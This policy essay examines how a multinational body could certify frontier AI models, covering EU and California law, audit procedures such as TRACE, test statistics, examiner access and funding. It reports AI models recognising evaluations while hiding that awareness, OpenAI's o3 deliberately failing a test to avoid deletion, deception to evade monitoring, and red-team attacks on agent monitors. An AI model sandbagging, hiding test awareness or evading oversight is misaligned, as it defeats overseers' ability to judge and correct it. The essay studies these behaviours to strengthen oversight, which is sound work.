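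California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The statute excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. This is sensible, because otherwise every successful honeypot might produce an incident report. But the exclusion keeps much of what developers learn about deception from tests out of the state's incident reports, and a model that deceives people only in real use will appear in them only if somebody notices.

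### When the Commission can examine a model itself

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models itself, rather than rely only on developers' reports. It may do so to investigate systemic risks, or when it lacks the information to judge whether a provider is complying with the law. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

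The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request as much access as the provider's own employees have. This may include the model's weights, its source code, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the examiners do, if this is necessary to protect the evaluation.

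Seth and Sankarapu, whose inventory covers instruments up to early 2026, assumed examiners could get much less access than these later powers allow. An examiner who can change a model's state could repeat a test while suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested. Switching off the logs would make it harder for a developer to learn the test and train its next model on it.

However, the Commission does not have to use these powers, so a model can reach the European market without such an examination. These examinations also need specialists. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter supported a call to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people, and warned that its hiring rules made it hard to recruit leading researchers.

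An examination does not produce a certificate either. It can lead to proceedings in which the Commission fines the provider. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep the model off the market as an interim measure before opening proceedings. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings, but it can reopen them if, for example, it relied on misleading information. A closed case is therefore not a finding that the model is safe. Other states would also have trouble checking the Commission's reasoning, because the evidence may contain business secrets that the Commission must protect.

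### California's reliance on disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lets the developer redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

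SB 53 does not set a pass mark for the model. It also gives outside evaluators no right of access, although the framework has to describe the developer's approach to using them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that considers the law a useful first step, objects that it provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement has to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

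Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer publishes the 200 clean runs from the simulated payments office as part of its risk assessment. If it had no reason to think that the model had recognised the test, it could comply with the law even though the result was misleading. If its own researchers had already found that the model misused the password when they suppressed its recognition of the test, publishing only the clean runs would be much harder to defend.

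SB 53 lacks the independent safety examinations in the vetoed SB 1047, but AGORA's summary of the law lists civil penalties for violations. Seth and Sankarapu say the civil penalties disappeared too, and argue that SB 53 kept SB 1047's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of enforcing them. The law's main weakness is that a penalty for a false statement has little effect if nobody outside the company can tell that the statement is false.

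An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of developers from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. The auditors would have checked whether each company followed its own safety protocols. Even these audits would not have established whether the protocols could detect a dangerous model.

### Narrower claims in Singapore

AI Verify avoids some of these problems by claiming less. Companies run standard tests on an AI system and complete a questionnaire about how they govern it. The tests cover properties such as bias and robustness to specified inputs, and other people can repeat them without access to the model's internals.

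Seth and Sankarapu consider this the best existing match between claims and evidence. The rating is green for these testable properties and amber for hidden objectives and deception, which the toolkit does not directly measure. A certificate based on AI Verify could reasonably state that a system met a particular limit on bias, but not that an agent was safe to leave in charge of a payments office.

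South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Seth and Sankarapu class it with the laws that accept behavioural evidence and documents, but they relied on secondary sources and consider this rating one of their most debatable. The rating is therefore weak evidence of what a Korean regulator would accept.

### Auditing the company or the model

Most of these instruments would better support a certificate about a developer's procedures than one about its model's behaviour. SB 53 requires a company to write a framework, follow it and publish its assessments. The EU code requires tests of the model itself, but the developer usually chooses the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office mainly receives the developer's account of how it reached that decision, sometimes with an outside evaluator's report.

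Such records could show a certifier that a company skipped a test, ignored a serious result or released a model before anyone had approved it. But the records could all be in order even if the model had recognised every test.

Newer American measures rely more on auditors. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California has turned to a registry of auditors. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also provides for an external auditor. Although an auditor's independence makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result, it does not make the tests behind a good result more informative. A certifier would therefore need to know whether the auditors had tested the model or only confirmed that the company had.

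Of the instruments discussed here, the Commission's powers under Article 92 come closest to an independent examination of how a frontier model behaves. AI Verify also tests behaviour, but to support much narrower claims. Neither currently combines deep access to a frontier model with a formal statement that other countries could rely on.

### Joint testing by national institutes

The institutes that test models for governments have begun to work together. According to CEPA's article, ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. Other countries, including China and Brazil, have since set up their own institutes.

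In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. Small differences in how the institutes ran the tests could change the results for the same model.

Singapore led a later exercise that tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. How well the models' safeguards worked depended on the language and the type of harm. AI graders also varied in reliability when the institutes compared them with human reviewers. A certificate based on English tests could therefore overstate a model's safety for people who use it in another language, whether or not the model recognised the tests.

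A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents for leaking sensitive information, helping with fraud and carrying out cyberattacks. Because such tests were still new, the institutes focused on problems with the methods and did not try to rank or approve the agents. These exercises are useful practice for a multinational certifier, but they do not show that two institutes would reach the same verdict if they tested a frontier model independently.

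Paskov and colleagues identified part of this problem in 2024. Besides internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, they wanted evaluations to have *portability*, meaning that different institutions can easily run them on their own equipment. The EU code adopts the other three as its criteria for rigorous evaluations but leaves out portability. The UK institute's free testing platform, Inspect, helps by letting institutes run the same tests, though each still has to get access to the model.

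No member of the network has to accept another member's results. The UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all of them were fixed before release. That work may have protected users everywhere, but it did not require any other government to treat the model as safe.

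## What a multinational certifier could require

Since no state has to accept another's test results, the members of a multinational certifier would first have to agree on how much proof is enough. They could choose among several standards, but those that establish more about a model are also harder to meet.

| Standard of proof | When the certifier would sign | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | The developer ran the required tests and reported every result | Low, but the certificate reveals little about the model |
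| Restricted | The claim survives a measured difference between tests and use | Realistic tasks and repeated testing |
| Quantified | The same, and the audit has a known detection rate | Dozens of specially trained models |
| Conclusive | No misaligned model could have passed | Nobody can currently meet it |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how far an auditor has to take the developer's word. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it for frontier developers generally. Its near-term goal for the most advanced developers is AAL-2, where auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the model might still deceive both the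 auditor and the company.

### Turning a developer's claim into a restricted one

Vishwarupe and colleagues, who defined the evaluation differential, also set out a procedure for measuring it, the Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation (TRACE). An auditor uses TRACE to work out how much of a developer's claim an existing test result supports.

The auditor first copies the developer's claim word for word, then restates it in measurable terms. Suppose the developer of the payments assistant claims that it "does not misuse credentials". The auditor might define misuse as using the administrator's password without permission, and settle on the claim that version 3.2 does this in fewer than one payment task in 1,000. The auditor also records how to score a run, whether a higher score is safer, and where people will use the model. Fixing the limit in advance stops either side from changing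 it after seeing the results.

Next, the auditor builds two sets of conditions, one like a test and one like real use. The test-like office might have invented suppliers and round sums, while the use-like one replays last month's real payments. Independent people try to sort samples from the two sets without being told which is which, and the auditor lists the features that distinguish them. Even if people can't tell the sets apart, the model may notice a difference they missed. Where real uses vary a lot, the auditor should build several use-like sets and check that the result doesn't depend on any one of them. An auditor who cannot build a defensible use-like set has to treat the claim as undetermined.

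The auditor then gathers four layers of evidence: how behaviour differs between the two sets, whether the model writes that it is being tested, whether its internal states show that it recognises the test, and which cues it reacts to. An outsider with ordinary access to the model can collect all of this except the evidence from internal states. Vishwarupe and colleagues put behaviour first partly so that independent audits do not depend on the developer's cooperation.

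Signs that a model recognises a test cannot replace measuring its behaviour. One of Anthropic's interpretability methods found such signs in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Nobody had measured how the model's behaviour differed between matched test-like and use-like conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore class the programming claim as undetermined, and would suspend any claim about destructive coding in real use until somebody measures this difference.

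To estimate the differential, the auditor runs the same tasks on the same version of the model in both sets of conditions and subtracts the use-like rate from the test-like rate. Suppose the assistant misuses the password in none of 3,000 test-like runs and in 12 of 3,000 use-like ones. The differential is −0.4 percentage points, and the use-like rate is four times the limit. The auditor can then remove the distinguishing features one at a time. If replacing the round sums with realistic ones raises misuse in the test-like office to 0.3%, the assistant was probably recognising the test by its round sums.

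Finally, the auditor publishes a restricted claim beside the original and explains the change. In this example, the restricted claim might read: "Version 3.2 did not misuse the password in 3,000 runs of the simulated office. It misused the password in about 0.4% of replayed payments, so the developer's claim does not hold in those conditions." The auditor also has to state the uncertainty in the estimate and how much of the original test was replayed, because replaying all of it will often be too expensive.

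A developer may already have much of the necessary data. OpenAI and Apollo measured misbehaviour in their work on scheming, both normally and with the model's reasoning about tests suppressed. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore think the main thing missing was a run in conditions like real use. But they have applied TRACE only to public accounts of past cases, and nobody yet knows how well it would work in a live audit.

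TRACE also gives a lot of power to whoever defines the use-like conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that if the developer alone defines them, the audit may authorise whatever the developer was already prepared to authorise. A multinational certifier could let the hospitals and ministries that will use the model challenge the conditions or add their own. A developer could also keep rewording its claim until a weak version passes. Publishing the original claim beside the restricted one makes this visible, but only to readers who compare the two.

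### How many clean runs are enough

If a model passes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because a model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every run. For 3,000 runs, the bound is about 0.1%.

This standard also rejects many good models. A model that fails one task in 2,000 is well within the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. The certifier can reject fewer good models by running longer tests and allowing some failures. Every row below gives at least 95% confidence that the true failure rate is under 0.1%.

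| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance that a model failing one task in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 30,000 | 20 | 92% |

These figures hold only if the runs are independent. If a tester repeats 100 scenarios 30 times each, and the model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than 100 would. The bound is then about 3%.

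Repeated attempts weaken this result, as they weaken Bowman's checks. A developer that submitted 14 versions, each with a true failure rate of one task in 1,000, would have about an even chance of having at least one pass. The certifier should therefore limit the number of attempts, or at least publish it.

The bound covers only conditions like those sampled, however many runs there are. If the assistant misuses the password only when closing the accounts at year end, and no run includes this task, three million clean runs would not reveal the problem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluations, adds that results become more variable as evaluators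 move from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together.

### Further requirements and their blind spots

A certifier could add requirements that deal with particular weaknesses in the tests.

| Requirement | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of evaluation awareness | Good results that depend on recognising the test | Recognition that researchers fail to suppress | Internal access or many repeated runs |
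| Minimum detection rate on unseen model organisms | Audits too weak to find known faults | Natural faults unlike the planted ones | Dozens of trained models |
| Held-out tests | Training that fits the model to the test | Recognition of an unfamiliar test | New tests for every round |
| Use-like environments | Behaviour that changes when a test looks artificial | Situations that nobody sampled | Private records and careful simulation |
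| Internal access | Some faults with no outward sign | Objectives that current tools cannot read | Specialists and security |
| Monitoring after release | Failures in conditions that no test included | Incidents that the monitor overlooks | Data collection and loss of privacy |
| Expiry on retraining | Certificates for a model that has since changed | New uses of an unchanged model | Repeated examinations |
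| Suspension after incidents | Continued reliance on a claim now in doubt | Incidents that nobody reports | Disruption for users |

A certifier that asked only how often a model recognises tests could reward a model for disclosing its recognition less often, even if it still recognised as many tests. O'Brien cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But the model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from its predecessor's 11%. A certifier should therefore ask for the misbehaviour rate with recognition suppressed as well as the ordinary rate. If the developer does not allow steering to suppress recognition, removing cues from outside, as in TRACE, is a weaker substitute.

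The certifier could require a minimum detection rate, which would test the audit as well as the model. It could plant faults in copies of the applicant's model, mix them with harmless copies, and count how many faults the auditors found and how many false alarms they raised. The developer must not have seen the faults before, or it could tune its audit to find them. To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches at least 90% of such faults, the auditors would have to find 29 out of 29. To show a rate of at least 98%, roughly the rate needed to lower a 5% probability of misalignment to 0.1%, they would need 149 out of 149. For comparison, AuditBench has 56 faulty models.

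The certifier would need to test the monitoring too. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found some. The certifier could require such an exercise before accepting a clean monitoring record as evidence.

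Certificates would also have to expire. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. For the payments assistant, retraining, a new tool or the removal of the manager's approval could each invalidate an assumption. Serious incidents would trigger a new review, and automated checks would look for unannounced changes between reviews.

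A certificate that expired with every update would be impractical for a developer that updates its model weekly. The certifier could approve small updates after a shorter examination, but the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect, since narrow training has led ordinary models to commit sabotage.

Suspension needs rules that everyone knows in advance. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the American government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way round the model's guardrails and told officials who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. Sexton objects that this was not the result of a systematic evaluation and that the public cannot tell whether another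 developer would have received the same treatment. A foreign hospital using the model would have known even less about what had gone wrong or when access would return.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, has a clearer procedure. A licensed private auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order. Sexton wants such decisions to have a time limit and to be reversible where possible. A multinational certifier would probably not have the power to switch off a model. It could suspend the model's certificate, publish the reason and the evidence needed to restore the certificate, and leave each state to decide whether its hospitals should keep using the model during the suspension.

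### Three sample certificates

These requirements would support some certificates much better than others. A narrow capability certificate could read:

> Using the tools and training methods in Annex A, the certifier's team could not get version 3.2 to complete more than 12 of 50 hacking exercises that the developer had not seen. This certificate expires if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools.

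The certifier would need secret exercises, a skilled team and permission to train the model on similar exercises, which makes sandbagging much harder. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 worked out the right answers but deliberately submitted a failing score, because it had read in a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted.

A certifier could issue this certificate today if the developer cooperated. The certifier would not have to claim that no other team could get a better result. A government worried about criminals with a large budget might want the certifier to repeat the exercises with more time and better tools.

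A certificate about conduct in use would need more evidence:

> In replayed payments from the offices in Annex B, version 3.2 used a password without permission in fewer than one task in 1,000 (95% confidence). This result applies only when the approval system in Annex C is in use. The certificate expires after six months, or earlier if the model, its tools or the approval system changes.

The certificate would require at least 3,000 independent runs, a measurement of how much the result changes when the model recognises a test, and monitoring to check the estimate after release. The offices would also have to share their payment records. OpenAI's simulations suggest that these methods can work for a developer's own chat and coding products, at least with the models tried so far. It is less clear whether they work in an office that the developer has never seen. A certifier could probably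 issue such a certificate now for a few well-studied uses, if it listed any cues that might have shown the model it was in a simulation.

The most ambitious certificate would also be the shortest:

> Version 3.2 has no hidden objectives.

To sign this, the certifier would need to know how often its methods detect hidden objectives that arise naturally, including kinds that nobody has imagined. No combination of current tests and internal evidence can provide that. The certifier could sign something weaker:

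> Auditors found no hidden objective in version 3.2. The same auditors found all 29 faults planted in copies of that version, which were of the kinds in Annex D. The certifier does not know how well this audit detects objectives that arise naturally.

Producing the evidence for this version would be expensive but would need no new science. The auditors might well miss some of the faults, but the greater risk is that a busy minister would read this version as if it were the shorter certificate. The second sentence should therefore appear wherever the developer advertises the first.

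### What examiners may see and publish

All three certificates depend on what the developer lets examiners do. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a useful model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what Anthropic removed.

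Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third, which adds employee-like access. A certifier could not work under first-tier terms, because the developer could hide a failure by blocking publication.

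Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The exclusion of customer data matters most for a certificate about conduct in use, because customers' records are the best evidence of how a model behaves with them. Anthropic could let examiners run their own grading software on those records inside its systems and take away only the totals. Anthropic is more flexible about the architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question really requires them.

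But voluntary terms can change. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. METR had its agreement ten days later. A certifier whose decisions affect several countries would need these rights in law or in a treaty, so that it did not have to renegotiate them each time it planned to publish unwelcome findings.

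Developers should still be able to correct mistakes. In May, METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix on the differences. If a certifier did this, other states could see whether a developer had corrected a factual error or talked the examiners out of a conclusion.

### Secrecy and trust between states

A certifier has to keep some tests secret so that developers cannot train on them, but a state that relies on the results will want to check them. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend holding back part of the method, disclosing the rest in stages and changing the tests regularly. The certifier could publish its method along with tests it no longer uses, and ask an institute in another country to write a second set of secret tests to the same specification. If the two sets gave very different results, the certifier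 would have to find out why before signing. Using two sets would nearly double the cost, and both might share a cue that exposes them as tests.

Foreign access to a model's weights is harder to arrange because anyone who stole them could run the model without its developer's safeguards. Examiners can avoid taking copies by working at the developer's offices, as METR's team does, or in a secure computing environment. They may still learn valuable secrets and attract attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. An international body with access to several companies' models would be a more tempting target.

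As a compromise, the developer's home country could do the most sensitive work while foreign examiners choose some of the tests and watch them run. The examiners would still have to trust that the model they saw tested was the one on sale. They could partly check this by giving the public version the same questions and comparing the answers.

There is some precedent for one outside body examining several competitors. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to a wide range of confidential information. But METR and all four developers are American. Chinese developers might not accept an American examiner on the same terms, and the American government might not accept a Chinese one.

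States could begin by recognising each other's evidence without promising to accept each other's verdicts. Suppose one country will tolerate password misuse in one payment task in 1,000 and another in only one in 10,000. A test of 3,000 runs with no misuse would be enough for the first country, but the second would need about 30,000. If the certifier publishes the upper bound on the misuse rate and the test conditions, both countries can use the work, and the second only has to pay for the extra runs. If the certifier issued only a verdict of "safe", one country would have to adopt the other's tolerance for risk.

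Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a registry, run jointly by national institutes, that would show which institution had audited each claim and with what restrictions. A small country could then see, for instance, that a certificate covered only English-language use, and add tests in its own language. The registry would not make an incompetent audit reliable, so states would also need some way to judge the auditors.

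Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. Governments would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An international version would give one country a reason to trust an auditor from another. But according to Altiorem's summary, *Frontier AI auditing*, the proposal focuses on developed Western jurisdictions, so it may need changes for countries with few specialists.

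Full mutual recognition could start with a few countries. Trager and colleagues think that even a very partial consensus on minimum standards, perhaps among a few major players, could grow if trade depended on it. Tying trade to the standards gives other countries a reason to join, but a country that risks losing imports may accept a certificate it does not trust. Recognising only the evidence behind a certificate creates less of this pressure, though developers would still face a separate decision in every country.

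### Who pays for the examination

An auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

Under one proposal, AI companies would pay into a common fund, and the fund, rather than the companies, would choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million for a leading developer. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Assessors would move on from a company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. For a multinational certifier, the member states could also help run the fund,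 so that companies from one or two countries did not control it.

AI evaluators are currently funded in different ways. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially independent, but Clubic reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for the first phase of another evaluation partnership. Anthropic thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it free access to their models. Critics such as the former White House adviser David Sacks still doubt its independence because METR and Anthropic have ties to the same AI safety movement. A pooled fund would do little about that objection, which concerns shared beliefs more than money, but appointing examiners from several countries and professions might help.

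Public funding avoids dependence on developers but can be too small. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton considers this too little to assess models systematically and wants at least $100 million a year. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. A multinational certifier with less money than the groups it was meant to oversee would have trouble hiring anyone able to check their work.

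### Would any model pass?

One objection to strict standards is that they would leave the certifier with nothing to certify. NPR reports that AI companies and outside evaluators agree that the science is far from able to ensure that systems always behave as people intend. If a certificate required that guarantee, no frontier model would pass. Developers would keep releasing models without certificates, and governments might lose interest in the certifier or press it to lower its standards.

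The certifier could reply that it does not have to certify everything at once. It could issue the hacking certificate now, and perhaps the payments one, and refuse to certify the claim about hidden objectives until the evidence improves. A refusal is also useful, because if an office learns that nobody can certify the assistant to work without a manager's approval, it has a good reason to keep requiring that approval. But a lenient certifier can make people trust a product they would otherwise have treated with caution. Altiorem notes that the auditing proposal cites the Boeing 737 MAX failures as a warning about excessive self-certification and commercial influence over safety.

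Demanding standards could still favour large companies. Thirty thousand test runs and 29 model organisms cost a small developer about as much as a large one with a similar model, but the large one can spread the cost over far more customers. Several measures would reduce this disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues would audit only companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art, and would expect less of those not at the front. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, each company's contribution would depend on how much it invests. The certifier could also build tests once and use them for every applicant.

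These measures do not solve the problem for developers that publish their models' weights. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model or run it privately, so the developer cannot monitor its use, and a certificate that expires on retraining would not cover the altered copies. A small company with a careful open-weight model could therefore fail to get a certificate that a large company gets for a closed model with the same faults. The certifier could instead certify a service that runs the open model with its own safeguards and monitoring. The company running the service would then be the applicant, and it might lack the training data or skills to provide the rest of the evidence.
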